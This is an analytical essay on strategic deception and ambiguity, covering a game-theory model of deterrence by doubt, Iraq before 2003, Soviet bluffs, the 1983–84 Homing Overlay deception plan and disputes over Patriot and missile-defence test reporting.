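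A simplified example, in which every weapons programme succeeds and the rare crazy states are ignored, shows how doubt can take the place of weapons. The big power has a 40% chance of being a dove, 50% of being an opportunist and 10% of being a hawk. An attack lowers the small power's payoff by 100 if it is unarmed and by 60 if it is armed, and a weapons programme lowers it by 10.

If inspectors always publish the truth, an unarmed state faces attack by opportunists and hawks, so it expects to lose 0.6 × 100 = 60. An armed state faces attack only by hawks and expects to lose 0.1 × 60 + 10 = 16, so every small power arms.

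Without inspections, an individual state's weapons no longer discourage an attack, because the big power can't see them. They still reduce the damage from an attack by 40, so they are worth their cost of 10 only if the chance of attack is at least 25%. But if no small power armed, opportunists would have nothing to fear and would all attack. In equilibrium, some small powers arm, and only the hawks and the boldest opportunists attack, which makes the chance of attack exactly 25%.

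The share of small powers that arm depends on how much opportunists could gain by attacking. Suppose their gain from attacking an unarmed state is spread evenly between 0 and 8, their payoff is 10 lower if the state they attack is armed, and they lose 2 by leaving an armed state alone. Then 70% of small powers arm, compared with 100% under inspections.

However, the chance of attack rises from 10% to 25%, and opportunists make all the additional attacks. Seven in ten of those attacks hit an armed state that the opportunist would have left alone if it had known about the weapons. The small power's expected loss rises from 16 to 25, while every type of big power is better off because it faces fewer weapons.

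Baliga and Sjöström found that this combination is possible in their full model, but it depends on the cost of weapons. If weapons are cheap enough, small powers are likely to arm anyway, and opportunists prefer inspections. If weapons are expensive enough, normal small powers stay unarmed even under inspection, and the big power gains nothing by tolerating ambiguity.

The big power can sometimes influence the outcome through cheap talk. In one equilibrium, only some opportunists demand inspections, because they alone would use the results. Doves and hawks both send a conciliatory message, since both want the small power to stay unarmed. But if hawks are too common relative to doves, the message no longer reassures the small power, and it arms anyway.

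### Iraq's two audiences

Baliga and Sjöström offer Iraq before the 2003 invasion as an example of "deterrence by doubt". After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group searched for weapons of mass destruction and questioned captured officials about Saddam Hussein's intentions. According to the *Regime Strategic Intent* chapter of the group's findings, known as the Duelfer report, Iraq lost most of its capability in 1991 and had essentially no militarily significant stocks by the mid-1990s. But Saddam believed that chemical weapons had stopped Iranian offensives in the 1980s, and that the threat of them had kept American-led forces from going beyond the liberation of Kuwait in 1991.

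Saddam wanted Iran, which he considered Iraq's main enemy, to think that he might still have the weapons. But he also needed the United Nations to believe that he had given them up, because it would not lift the sanctions that were ruining Iraq's economy otherwise. He thought the UN's failure to reach a firm conclusion made Iran more cautious. He feared that thorough inspections would expose Iraq's weakness, and compared them to a blow on a warrior's wrist that disables the whole arm.

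Saddam also misjudged the United States, thinking that fear of casualties would prevent an American invasion and that any attack would be limited. In the autumn of 2002, after President Bush had threatened action at the UN, Saddam asked his ministers, "What can they discover, when we have nothing?" Some were not convinced. Abd-al-Tawab Huwaysh, who was in charge of military industry, began to wonder whether Saddam had hidden something, because he could not understand why the Americans would make such threats without irrefutable information. The year before, Saddam had asked Huwaysh whether he had any programmes that Saddam didn't know about.

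Iraq readmitted inspectors in November 2002, and in December Saddam told officials to cooperate fully. The inspectors carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites before the UN withdrew them on 18 March 2003. The American-led coalition considered the cooperation too little and too late.

The Iranian half of this story resembles the model. Saddam feared that proof of weakness would invite an attack, and maintaining doubt took fewer resources than building weapons. But it is far from clear that the doubt deterred anyone. Between 1998 and 2003, Iraqi leaders thought an early Iranian attack unlikely, partly because of poor readiness and morale in Iran's forces. Doubt was also only a temporary substitute for weapons, since Saddam intended to rebuild them once sanctions ended.

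The American side of the Iraq case shows a limit of the model, which includes only one big power. A suspicion that makes one enemy cautious can give another a reason to attack. Under Baliga and Sjöström's assumptions, a big power convinced that a government is crazy is more inclined to attack if it thinks that government is armed. Even a fully open Iraq might not have avoided invasion, because a hawk would have attacked anyway.

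The evidence about Saddam's motives is also imperfect. It comes largely from prisoners who feared prosecution, and they did not all give the same explanation. One former minister attributed Saddam's refusal to admit weakness to ego and said Saddam never spoke openly about bluffing.

### What a rival does when it believes a boast

A rival that believes a boast may hold back, but it may also build more weapons of its own if it has the time and money. Mahnken recounts that the Soviet air force staged a flypast in 1955 that made its small fleet of M-4 Bison bombers look much larger. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, did the same with missiles. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in 1957, he boasted about its long-range rockets, and American politicians warned of a "missile gap".

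The United States was ahead. By 1961 American satellites were photographing Soviet territory, so the US government no longer had to rely on Soviet claims to judge Soviet strength. Mahnken says President Kennedy called Khrushchev's bluff by letting him know that the Americans knew they were ahead. Khrushchev's boasts had given Americans who wanted a larger missile force a powerful argument, and exposing the bluff did not remove any missiles that argument had helped justify.

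The Soviet Union began two very expensive programmes, the MiG-25 interceptor and the SA-5 anti-aircraft missile, to counter high-flying, fast American aircraft such as the XB-70 bomber. The United States never deployed most of those aircraft, and its bombers instead flew at low altitude, where the MiG-25 and SA-5 were much less useful.

This required no deception, because the American programmes were real until the government cancelled them. The money spent on Soviet defences was not necessarily all wasted either, since they may have helped to push American bombers down to low altitude.

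Whether a believed overstatement deters a rival, provokes it or wastes its money depends partly on the decision the rival faces and partly on whether the weapons it builds in response would be useful against what the bluffer really has. A government considering an attack next week can only go ahead or hold back, while one planning its forces for the next decade can build more weapons. Missiles built to close a gap that doesn't exist can still destroy cities, but an interceptor designed for high altitude is a poor defence against a low-flying bomber. If a bluff costs 1 unit of money and makes the rival waste 10, the bluffer benefits. If the rival instead spends the 10 on missiles and the bluffer has to spend 12 in reply, the bluff has cost the bluffer 13.

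The rival's habits also matter. The Soviet Union spent about 15% of its military budget on air defence even after long-range missiles had arrived, so American planners had good reason to expect that a new bomber would make it spend more on it. In 1987 Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger claimed that American bombers had already forced the Soviet Union to invest more than $120 billion in such defences. But he was arguing for the Pentagon's budget, and a country so committed to air defence might have spent much of that money anyway.

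Relative wealth also affects whether the strategy works. The Soviet economy was so much smaller than the American one that the United States could sometimes afford to spend more than it made its rival spend. Mahnken doubts that this would work against China. He also stresses that a government must know a great deal about a rival to predict its response. The United States took decades to understand Soviet decision-making in detail, and in his view it has made no comparable effort to understand China or Russia today.

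## The Homing Overlay Experiment and the plan to deceive the Soviet Union

In 1983 the US Army was ready to fake a successful missile-defence test to deceive the Soviet Union. The test was part of the Homing Overlay Experiment, which consisted of four flights in 1983 and 1984. If the interceptor narrowly missed, an explosive on the target would destroy the target anyway, and Soviet observers would think they had seen a hit. The interceptor never came close enough for the trick to work before the Pentagon abandoned the plan. The fourth flight ended in a genuine collision, but nine years later former officials denounced it as a fake.

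### Hitting a warhead by collision

Earlier American interceptors carried nuclear warheads because they could not hit a missile precisely. In the 1970s, better infrared sensors and computers made a direct collision look possible, according to *The Homing Overlay Experiment* (2007), an article in The Eagle by the Army's missile-defence historians. The experiment was meant to test whether an interceptor could hit a missile directly.

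Each flight began with a mock warhead launched from Vandenberg Air Force Base in California towards Kwajalein Atoll, about 4,500 miles away in the Pacific. On the fourth flight, a radar at Kwajalein detected the target, and the interceptor took off about 20 minutes after the target's launch. The interceptor's first two stages came from the Minuteman I, an old nuclear missile, according to *Lockheed HOE*, an entry in a directory of American rockets.

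Above the atmosphere, the interceptor's computer predicted where the target would be and pointed a heat-detecting infrared sensor there. Once the sensor detected something, the computer determined which object in view was the real target and refined its estimate of the target's path. Just before reaching the target, the kill vehicle unfolded a 13-foot net of metal spokes so that it could hit a target that its body alone would have missed. The two approached each other at more than four miles per second.

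The first three flights missed, which Mahnken attributes to mechanical problems. The Army's historians call these flights "not completely successful" and say they supplied 90% of the data the experiment needed. *Hit-to-Kill*, a companion article in the same issue, calls them failures. Engineers can learn a great deal from a flight that misses its target, but a rival watching from a distance can see only that it missed.

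On 10 June 1984 the fourth interceptor hit its target more than 100 nautical miles above the Earth. Radar and optical sensors at Kwajalein, and instruments on an aircraft, confirmed the target's destruction.

### An explosive for near misses

The most authoritative account of the deception is *Ballistic Missile Defense* (Spencer, Walter and colleagues, 1994), a report by GAO (then the General Accounting Office), which investigates federal programmes for Congress. The report describes a plan to be used only if the interceptor passed near the target without hitting it.

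The Army fitted the target with an explosive and a sensor to set it off. If the interceptor narrowly missed, the explosive would blow the target apart as the interceptor passed, and a distant observer would have trouble telling the explosion from a collision. The deception couldn't disguise a wide miss, because an explosion with no interceptor nearby would have looked suspicious. Stars and Stripes' *Star Wars tests allegedly rigged to deceive Soviets* (1994) reported from GAO's findings that, on the flights the plan covered, the interceptor missed by too much to fool anyone.

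The planners hoped to change what the Soviet Union believed about American missile defences, influence arms-control negotiations, and affect Soviet spending on countermeasures. Mahnken adds that the deception began as a way to deny Moscow accurate information and only later became an attempt to make it waste money.

Accounts differ on how many flights the plan covered. GAO found that it was in place for the first two and that the Pentagon dropped it before the third. Mahnken says the test directors intended to use the explosive on the first three attempts, and Stars and Stripes also describes three flights under the plan. GAO's version is more likely to be right, since its investigators worked from the programme's records. It also fits one of the reasons Mahnken gives for ending the deception, that the first two misses had made it hard to present the system as reliable. Some of the deception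 hardware remained on the target after the plan ended, which may explain the confusion. GAO found that this hardware did not interfere with the interceptor.

The deception plan was older than the Strategic Defense Initiative, the programme people usually associate with it. President Reagan announced the initiative, which critics nicknamed "Star Wars", in March 1983 as a research effort to protect the United States from nuclear missiles. The first Homing Overlay flight had taken place that February, when the deception plan was already in force.

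### Why the Pentagon gave it up

Mahnken, drawing on the GAO report, lists four reasons for the decision besides the two misses. Officials concluded that the risk of discovery outweighed the likely benefits, because the Soviet government would have less respect for American technology in general if it caught the Americans bluffing. The Strategic Defense Initiative was growing larger and more complicated, which made the deception harder to keep up. The deception was also awkward to manage within the bureaucracy, and it occupied staff whom programme managers wanted for other work.

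The earlier model of an attacker shows why discovery would have been so damaging. The numbers are the same: a 40% chance of a good defence that stops 80% of attacks, otherwise a poor one that stops 30%, and a threshold of 60%. Suppose the attacker watches one test and sees a hit.

| What the attacker believes about the test | Chance that a good defence appears to hit | Chance that a poor defence appears to hit | Expected interception rate after a hit | Attacker's response |
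|---|---|---|---|---|
| The test is honest | 80% | 30% | 62% | holds back |
| An explosive disguises half of all misses | 90% | 65% | 54% | attacks |

The attacker in the second row discounts every hit, including the real ones. If the United States had faked a hit in 1983 and the Soviet Union had found out, the real hit in 1984 would have persuaded fewer people in Moscow. A defender who expects to have a working system soon therefore has more to lose from a fake than one who expects to keep failing.

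The Army never faked a hit, but when Americans learned in 1993 that it had considered doing so, many doubted the real hit.

### The allegations of 1993

In August 1993 the *New York Times* published accusations by four unnamed former Reagan administration officials. *Star Wars 'fake' fooled the world* (Reeves, 1993) summarised their claim that the project's managers had rigged the fourth flight after the first three failed. "We put a beacon with a certain frequency on the target vehicle," one scientist said, adding that the interceptor carried a receiver. The scientist said the motive was the budget, because without a success "we would lose hundreds of millions of dollars in Congress". The officials also said that false information had reached closed congressional briefings, and that Caspar Weinberger, then defense secretary, had approved the deception programme.

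Weinberger called the claim that Congress had been deceived "a pile of nonsense". Other defenders of the test disputed the claim's technical details. The Christian Science Monitor's *Hasty Judgment on Star Wars Test* reported that Frank Gaffney, a former Pentagon official, argued that the interceptor had no receiver and so could not have followed a radio signal. The target did transmit one, but only so that people on the ground could track it for safety. Daniel Graham, a retired general who campaigned for missile defence, pointed out that radio guidance would have required a different guidance system, which would have had to work perfectly on its first test. He added that many of the contractor's engineers would have had to take part in the fraud.

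Army officials also denied rigging the test, but according to Aviation Week (1993), they acknowledged that people could have misinterpreted some of their actions. The Independent's *Test inquiry* (1993) reported that Les Aspin, the new defense secretary, had ordered an inquiry. Senator David Pryor of Arkansas also asked GAO to investigate.

| Accusation in 1993 | What GAO found in 1994 |
|---|---|
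| The hit in June 1984 was a fake | The interceptor and target really collided, and the collision destroyed the target |
| A beacon on the target guided the interceptor | The interceptor's own infrared sensor guided it |
| The programme tried to deceive the Soviet Union | A plan to do so existed for the first two flights, but had no effect on their results |
| Officials misled Congress about the test | They did not misrepresent the interceptor's performance, but they never disclosed the deception plan or the changes that made the target easier to detect |

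The accusers were right that a deception programme had existed but wrong about the most serious charge. They may have heard of the programme, known that the target carried a beacon and unusual hardware, and drawn the wrong conclusion. That is only a guess, but it would explain why people with inside knowledge described a fraud that the records contradict.

Weinberger's defence does not fit the findings perfectly either. He told the Monitor that there was no reason to deceive Moscow, because "They knew what we were doing", but at least some of the department's officials had thought otherwise in 1983, since they had prepared an explosive to deceive Moscow.

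GAO's investigation covered five questions, all about the Homing Overlay Experiment. It did not examine the broader accusation that officials had put other false data about missile defence into secret briefings. In 1992 GAO had already accused senior officials of publicly exaggerating the results of four of seven key flight experiments in the Strategic Defense Initiative, according to Aviation Week (1992). The officials disputed most of those charges.

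### An easier target

The fourth flight raises a different problem from the explosive. The Army was unsure how well the interceptor's sensor would perform, so it made the target more visible in infrared, which Mahnken describes as illuminating the target. GAO considered the change reasonable, but the Pentagon did not tell Congress about it.

The change was useful because an interceptor has to find its target before it can steer towards it. The heat that reaches a sensor from a distant object falls with the square of the distance. If the sensor needs a fixed amount of heat to detect the target, doubling the target's brightness lets the sensor detect it from about 1.4 times as far away.

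Suppose a sensor can first detect an ordinary warhead at 200 miles. At a closing speed of four miles per second, the interceptor has 50 seconds to correct its course. The sensor could detect a target twice as bright at about 283 miles, which would allow 71 seconds. A target four times as bright would allow 100 seconds. These figures are illustrative, but they show that a brighter target is easier to steer toward as well as to detect.

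Engineers have good reasons to run a test like this, because if the sensor had failed to find the target, the flight could not have shown whether the rest of the system could guide the interceptor to a collision. The hit proved that it could when the sensor detected the target well enough, but not that the sensor would detect a real Soviet warhead that well, and the Soviet Union had no reason to make its warheads brighter.

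According to Spencer and colleagues, the experiment was supposed to use a target representative of Soviet warheads. A legislator who knew this and heard only that the interceptor had hit would naturally have concluded that intercepting Soviet warheads was achievable. To that extent the announcement overstated the result, even though the hit was real and GAO cleared the Army of misrepresenting it. One more sentence in the Army's report to Congress would have corrected the impression.

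After GAO reported, Senator Pryor still believed that the changes to the target were part of a pattern of deception, while GAO described them as secretive but not deceptive. The disagreement is partly about motive, and the evidence for a bad motive is weak. Doubts about the sensor were a sufficient reason to brighten the target. But they do not explain why the Pentagon hid the change from the people paying for the programme, and GAO's approval of the engineering does not justify that secrecy.

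The Army's history is selective in a similar way. The article in The Eagle quotes GAO's conclusion that the beacon could not have rigged the test, and complains that newspapers hardly reported the findings. It mentions neither the plan to fake a hit nor the brighter target. Its quotations in the Army's defence may be accurate, but a reader who relied on it would think that GAO had found nothing awkward.

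### Can a government deceive its rival but not its legislature?

The deception plan was aimed at Moscow, but Congress would have seen the same test. The Los Angeles Times' *Congress, Soviets Fooled on 'Star Wars,' Paper Says* reported that one officer told the *New York Times* the programme "wasn't designed to deceive Congress" and that others had used it improperly. GAO found no evidence that the Pentagon had deceived Congress about the fourth flight. But if the interceptor had passed within a few feet of the target in 1983 and the explosive had gone off, the Army would have had to announce a hit, or at least let people believe in one, because a public correction would have ended the deception. Members of Congress would then have voted on the next budget with the same false belief that the Army wanted Soviet leaders to hold.

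The obvious remedy is to tell Congress in secret, but the secret could leak. If 20 members and staff knew the truth, and each had a 2% chance of revealing it in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 33%. Telling only two people would reduce the risk to 4%, but almost everyone who voted on the budget would still be misinformed.

Budget cuts can also reveal the deception. A legislature that learns a success was faked may want to spend less on the system, and the Soviet Union could read about the cuts in an American newspaper. To protect the bluff, informed legislators would have to keep voting as though the success were real. They could do that for one inexpensive test, but it would be much harder to justify for a large programme. The Strategic Defense Initiative as a whole had cost over $30 billion by the end of fiscal year 1993, according to GAO.

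The people running the deception also have little incentive to correct the legislature, because a fake hit that impresses Moscow protects their funding, whether or not they intend it to. The scientist who described the fourth test as rigged was apparently wrong about the rigging, but the fear of losing funding is believable, and it would have been just as strong after a near miss in 1983.

A government can sometimes deceive an adversary without deceiving its own legislators. It could feed false documents to a foreign spy without publishing them, as the United States allegedly did with stealth aircraft. Legislators would then never see the false information or base a budget on it. A flight test is poorly suited to this kind of deception because it produces a simple public result that every audience will hear about.

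Some former officials defended the practice by saying that most countries use deception to make their enemies waste resources. The Christian Science Monitor's *Reagan's Strategic Deception Initiative*, an opinion article written before GAO reported, replied that the damage to trust at home was incalculable, and that Americans might begin to wonder how much other research was false. The article wrongly treated the 1984 hit as a proven fraud. That mistake tends to support its argument, because the author could not check the test and no longer trusted the people who had run it.

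### How much Moscow was affected

The former officials claimed in 1993 that the deception had helped persuade the Soviet Union to spend tens of billions of dollars on countermeasures. The Homing Overlay plan never faked a hit, so a fake hit cannot have influenced that spending. Observers of the first three flights would have seen them fail. If the fourth flight made the Soviet government more worried, it was because of a real collision, though Soviet analysts may not have known that the target was easier to see than a normal warhead.

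The evidence that missile defence frightened Soviet leaders is about the Strategic Defense Initiative as a whole. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, recalled that the leadership "treated Reagan's statement as a real threat" and believed that American technical potential "had scored again". Mahnken, who quotes him, adds that other Soviet policymakers' memoirs agree. Soviet leaders knew that their economy was in difficulty, which made an expensive competition unattractive, and the initiative highlighted how far they had fallen behind in computers and microelectronics.

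Reagan made the announcement more than a year before the only successful Homing Overlay flight. If Soviet leaders took it seriously from the beginning, they were reacting to America's reputation for technology and the president's evident commitment. A fake hit might have reinforced their belief, but it wasn't needed to create it. The Pentagon's worry about being caught was sensible, because the bluff risked damaging a reputation that already did much to make the announcement credible.

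Leaders can also be afraid without changing what their country builds. Pavel Podvig, a specialist in Russian nuclear forces, has examined Soviet documents from the period and concluded that the initiative changed Soviet weapons programmes little. In Podvig's account, Soviet officials soon found ways to respond without entering a technological race in missile defence. They could concentrate on missiles that would get through a defence, which they were already good at building.

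Dobrynin and Podvig could both be right. A government may be alarmed by an announcement, then learn from its experts that the cheapest response is close to what it was already doing. Memoirs are better evidence of the alarm and programme documents of the spending, but neither supports the claim that the deception cost Moscow tens of billions of dollars. That claim would need evidence that Soviet officials began or enlarged projects because of false American information, and a way to separate the cost of those projects from what the Soviet Union would have spent on countering the initiative anyway.

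## How missile-defence test records overstate performance

Officials can give people too much confidence in a missile defence without reporting anything false. They can define success loosely, analyse the most convenient part of the data, test under easy conditions or leave awkward failures out of the count. Estimates of one American system's success rate in the 1991 Gulf War ranged from nearly 100% to almost zero, depending heavily on how success was defined.

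### What counted as a success in the Gulf War

Iraq fired about 80 modified Scuds, short-range ballistic missiles of Soviet design, at Israel and Saudi Arabia. The American Patriot system engaged about 44 of them, meaning it launched at least one missile at each. A Patriot explodes near its target and sprays it with pellets, whereas the interceptor in the Homing Overlay Experiment had to collide with its target. *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999) puts the Patriot's lethal distance at 5 to 10 metres.

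Television viewers saw explosions in the night sky and took them for hits. Time's *Was Gulf War Hardware Oversold?* reports that the American commander, General Norman Schwarzkopf, once claimed 33 Patriot successes out of 33, and that President Bush claimed 41 out of 42. The later figures come from Sullivan and colleagues, the House Committee on Government Operations' *Performance of the Patriot Missile System* (1992) and GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992).

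| Date | Figure | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| February 1991 | 98% | Scuds that President Bush said Patriots had intercepted |
| March 1991 | 96% | the Army's overall success rate |
| May 1991 | 69% | the Army's overall success rate |
| April 1992 | 59% | the Army's overall success rate |
| April 1992 | 52% | warheads that the Army believed Patriots had destroyed |
| April 1992 | 25% | warheads that the Army had high confidence Patriots had destroyed |
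| September 1992 | about 9% | engagements for which GAO found strong evidence of a destroyed warhead |

Part of the decline came from better analysis and part from a change in what the figures measured. Hildreth (1992), in *Evaluation of U.S. Army Assessment of Patriot Antitactical Missile Effectiveness*, explained to Congress that the Army recorded a "warhead kill" when the Patriot made the Scud's warhead explode, burn or fail. It recorded a "mission kill" when the Patriot diverted the Scud and the defended area suffered no significant damage. Davis (1992), in *Operation Desert Storm*, told Congress on GAO's behalf that the Patriot project manager's 70% success rate counted both kinds of kill. The manager ignored damage from falling fuel tanks, although the Army had described the tank as an effective weapon. Israeli analysts treated any explosion on the ground as a failure, so the same engagement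 could be a success by the Army's count and a failure by Israel's. Slate's *How good are those Patriot missiles?* (2003) describes one reputed success over Riyadh in which the Patriot broke a Scud into several large pieces. One piece hit an office building, killing one person and injuring scores.

It was also hard to tell whether a Patriot had diverted a Scud, because the Scuds, which Iraq had lengthened to increase their range, often broke up on the way down and followed erratic paths. Sullivan and colleagues calculated that hits from a few 50-gram pellets would hardly deflect a warhead, though the blast or damage to the warhead's shape might.

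The Army's evidence that Patriots had destroyed warheads was weak too. The Army relied on a laboratory report that assumed a Patriot had destroyed the warhead unless somebody found damage on the ground. Davis found that some units never looked for damage. A single engineer inspected the Saudi sites days or weeks after the attacks, often after people had filled the craters and removed the debris. If Patriots had destroyed no warheads, but 40% of the warheads had failed by themselves or fallen where nobody looked, the Army's rule would still have given a success rate of 40%. The House committee noted that some Scuds that no Patriot had engaged also broke up and landed as duds.

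Reports from Patriot crews were unreliable. Davis found several cases in which operators reported destroying more warheads than Iraq had launched. Hildreth compared this with the mistaken American attack on an Iranian airliner in 1988, when one sailor pressed the wrong button 23 times and later reported pressing the right one a few times. The Patriot's computer records were also unreliable, because the computer could record a probable kill when the missile exploded at six times the required distance. Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), told the committee that the chance of hitting the target with a pellet falls with the square of the distance. At six times the distance, the chance is one thirty-sixth as great.

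GAO's 9% is about four of the 44 engagements. The strong evidence included a recovered Scud with Patriot fragments or fragment holes in it. For another 16% of engagements, GAO found weaker evidence, such as tracking data that placed a Patriot close to the Scud. The 9% measures what the Army could prove, so the real success rate may have been higher. But GAO's review does not support the idea that Patriots destroyed half of the warheads.

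The Army told Congress that Patriot had delivered "a miracle performance" and that it could not measure results in a war as it would on a test range. It had a point, since the Scuds were faster than the missiles Patriot's designers had in mind, and the Army and its contractor had adapted the software in less than a week. Charles Zraket, a former president of the research organisation MITRE, added that dozens of Scuds, each carrying 500 to 600 pounds of explosive, should have caused unmistakable devastation in the cities. Its absence suggested to him that something had stopped the warheads from exploding. Patriots may have done so in some cases, but many of the Scuds were badly made and others fell in the desert or the sea.

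### What the television pictures could show

Postol and an MIT colleague, George Lewis, looked for better evidence in news footage. Their paper, *Video Evidence on the Effectiveness of Patriot during the 1991 Gulf War* (1993), found many misses and a few hits that failed to destroy the warhead. Peter Zimmerman, a physicist who testified alongside Postol, objected that a news camera records only 30 frames a second. A Scud travels so far between frames that a well-timed explosion will appear to be behind it. *Postol's Video Analysis* (GAO, 1992) reported similar objections from several experts and concluded that the footage could not show how many Scuds the Patriots had hit or missed. GAO did not do its own technical review of the videos.

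Lewis and Postol's method allows for the gap between frames. They measured how far a Scud appeared to move from one frame to the next, a distance that can be called *J*. In the first frame that showed the Patriot's explosion, they measured how far the Scud was from it and divided by *J* to get a number *N*. The explosion must have happened since the previous frame, so the Scud had moved by no more than *J* in the meantime. The true miss distance was therefore at least

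(*N* − 1) × *J*.

They called an attempt a clear miss only if *N* was 3 or more. A Scud at high altitude travelled about 2 kilometres a second, or 67 metres between frames, so a clear miss meant a distance of at least 133 metres, and the pellets were lethal only within 10 metres. Filming the Scud at an angle would make distances look shorter than they were, so it could not make a hit look like a clear miss.

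Sullivan and colleagues, who had served on an American Physical Society panel, examined the technical objections to this method and found them "largely wanting". Zimmerman and engineers from Raytheon, Patriot's main contractor, replied in *Response to Science & Global Security Article* that Postol and Lewis's criteria virtually guaranteed that every engagement would count as a failure. This objection is stronger for engagements where the explosion hid the Scud than for those where the Patriot missed by more than 100 metres.

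The footage covered at least 27 of the 44 engagements. If Patriots destroyed none of those 27 warheads, they could have destroyed at most 17 of the 44, or 39%, so the Army's figure of 52% would be impossible.

The House committee thought that many who claimed success, probably including Bush and Schwarzkopf, did not know their claims were false. Even so, Patriot's apparent success helped to justify improvements to the system, more money for the Strategic Defense Initiative and plans for a limited defence of the United States, according to Hildreth.

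### The sensor flight of June 1997

Boeing and TRW were jointly competing to supply the kill vehicle for what became Ground-based Midcourse Defense. In June 1997 a rocket carried Boeing's infrared sensor into space to observe a mock warhead and eight decoys. The test did not attempt an interception. After the flight, TRW's software analysed the sensor's data and ranked the objects by how likely each was to be the warhead. The companies reported that the software had correctly identified the warhead. They called the test a "success" and the sensor's performance "excellent".

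The sensor did not cool to the intended temperature, its power supply created noise, and it often detected objects that were not there. GAO's *Missile Defense* (2002) found that TRW based its claim on about a third of the signals the sensor collected. Most of the excluded signals came from early in the flight, when the sensor's temperature was fluctuating. TRW also left out several seconds near the end. When the companies later included some of those seconds, the software began to rank one decoy higher, although it still ranked the warhead first.

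Leaving out bad data can be good engineering. Boeing said the final images were blurred because the sensor was flying past the objects, which would not happen to a kill vehicle on a collision course. But choosing which data to use can also produce a good result by luck. Software that picked one of nine objects at random would find the warhead 11% of the time. An analyst who could try it on three separate parts of the flight and report the best result would find the warhead 30% of the time. There is no proof that TRW did this, and TRW said the software available at the time could not process the full data set. GAO could not determine whether the excluded data would have changed the ranking.

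In February 1996, before the flight, an engineer named Nira Schwartz told TRW that a planned addition to the software could not extract the features needed to identify objects. TRW fired her in March, and in April she sued it under a law that lets private citizens bring fraud cases on the government's behalf. She later added the claim that TRW had misrepresented the 1997 results. Postol took up the case and wrote to the White House in May 2000, alleging that the companies had tampered with the data and that the simplest decoys could defeat the system.

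Two groups had already examined the software for the Pentagon. A companion GAO report, also published in February 2002, explains why neither could settle the question:

- **Nichols Research**, a Pentagon contractor, tested the software on simulated objects and gave it perfect knowledge of how they would look. It did not use data from the flight.
- **The Phase One Engineering Team**, scientists from federally funded research centres, used flight data that Boeing and TRW had already selected and processed. It got essentially the same results as TRW.

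The Justice Department relied mainly on these two reviews when it decided in 1999 not to join Schwartz's lawsuit.

GAO concluded that the companies had disclosed the main results and problems to the programme office by April 1998. It criticised words such as "excellent" because nobody had defined them. Boeing had set numerical requirements for the sensor before the flight, but decided not to judge the sensor by most of them because it already knew about some of the problems.

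An analyst who worked on GAO's review later accused the agency of protecting the companies. Representative Howard Berman had asked whether TRW or others had falsified or covered up data, but GAO instead addressed whether they had disclosed the key results and limitations to the programme office. The analyst also doubted officials' accounts of an August 1997 meeting at which the companies had supposedly explained every problem aloud. GAO acknowledged in its reports that nobody could produce a record of those conversations. An internal inquiry found only that GAO had failed to follow procedure by not formally telling Berman that the question had changed.

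The changed question matters whether or not anyone acted improperly, because a result can still be flattering when the company has told its customer exactly how it was reached. The deputy manager of the office that received the warnings said the office had not passed the oral warnings on to the rest of the Pentagon. A few specialists therefore knew what "excellent" meant, while other officials could easily have taken it at face value.

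### One balloon instead of eight decoys

Patriot did well in tests before it did badly in the 1991 Gulf War. According to Hildreth, the Army said the version it used in the war had succeeded in all its engineering tests against missiles. But Cirincione (1998) points out in *How Will New Ballistic Missile Defense Systems Perform in Combat?* that the tests had not included Scuds that broke up in flight, although people had seen this happen during the Iran–Iraq War. In 1991, about 30% of the Patriots went after Scud debris and another 15% after false targets caused by radar interference.

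Tests of the ground-based system also left out difficulties. The programme had planned to use the same nine objects in its first two intercept attempts as in the sensor flight. Instead, it used the mock warhead and one large balloon in those attempts, in October 1999 and January 2000, and again in July 2000.

Removing decoys from a test can greatly raise the success rate. A kill vehicle that hits whatever it aims at 80% of the time would stop 80% of attacks if it could always recognise the warhead, but only about 9% if it had to choose at random among nine objects that look the same. A test using a balloon that looks very different from the warhead is therefore weak evidence of how the system would handle a decoy made to resemble one. Nichols and the engineering team both warned that TRW's software depended on knowing in advance what the objects looked like, which an enemy would not reveal.

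The testers also knew roughly when the target would take off and where it would go. In several early tests, the mock warhead carried a radio beacon because the radar that would track it in a finished system did not yet exist. The kill vehicle used its own sensors for the final approach, but data from the beacon helped to plan the interceptor's course. This beacon therefore made the interception easier, unlike the Homing Overlay beacon.

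The programme's defenders had a good reason for starting with simple targets. The independent Welch Panel reported that American programmes had not yet shown they could reliably hit a warhead by collision, and thought they should do so before trying to distinguish the warhead from decoys. A simple target, like the brightened one in the Homing Overlay Experiment, lets engineers test the steering separately. The panel wanted no decoys, so the programme's single balloon made the test slightly harder than the panel had recommended.

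The internal debate that GAO describes gives only limited support to Postol's charge that the programme removed decoys to hide the sensor's weakness. Boeing and TRW wanted fewer decoys and said a decoy might not deploy as expected. But Raytheon, whose kill vehicle the programme had chosen by the time of the intercept attempts, recommended keeping all nine objects and was confident it could find the warhead. A senior official also objected to the reduction because the system needed more complete testing.

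An easy test is not dishonest if the testers say how easy it was, but the harder tests still have to follow.

### Why fear of failure leads to easier tests

Engineers learn most from a test when they don't know how it will end, but people running a programme that needs money would rather be sure of the result. The sociologist Harry Collins distinguishes experiments, whose results are uncertain, from public demonstrations, which the organisers have usually practised until they are confident of the result. One of his examples of a demonstration is a 1984 British test in which the electricity authority crashed a train into a nuclear-fuel container in front of television cameras. Spectators may mistake a demonstration for an experiment and conclude that the system has survived a serious attempt to find its weaknesses.

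The ground-based system's flights had to serve both purposes. Suppose engineers think there is a 30% chance that an interceptor has a serious flaw. Without the flaw, it would pass an easy test 95% of the time and a hard one 80%. With the flaw, it would pass the easy test 90% of the time but the hard one only 20%.

| | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a public failure | 6.5% | 38% |
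| Chance of a flaw after a pass | 29% | 10% |
| Chance of a flaw after a failure | 46% | 63% |

Engineers learn little when an interceptor passes the easy test, but a manager who expects Congress to cut the budget after a failure will prefer that test. The manager can accurately call the result a successful intercept. An informed legislator would give the pass little weight, but many legislators will know only that the interceptor hit its target.

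Contracts can also give developers a strong incentive to make a test as easy as the rules allow, if one hit can lead to a production order. Cirincione reported in 1998 that the contracts for THAAD, another American missile defence, allowed the Pentagon to order production after a single successful intercept. By then, THAAD had missed in all four attempts, against specially designed targets with known trajectories. The Pentagon had also cut the flights planned before the next stage of development from 20 to nine, partly to stay on schedule.

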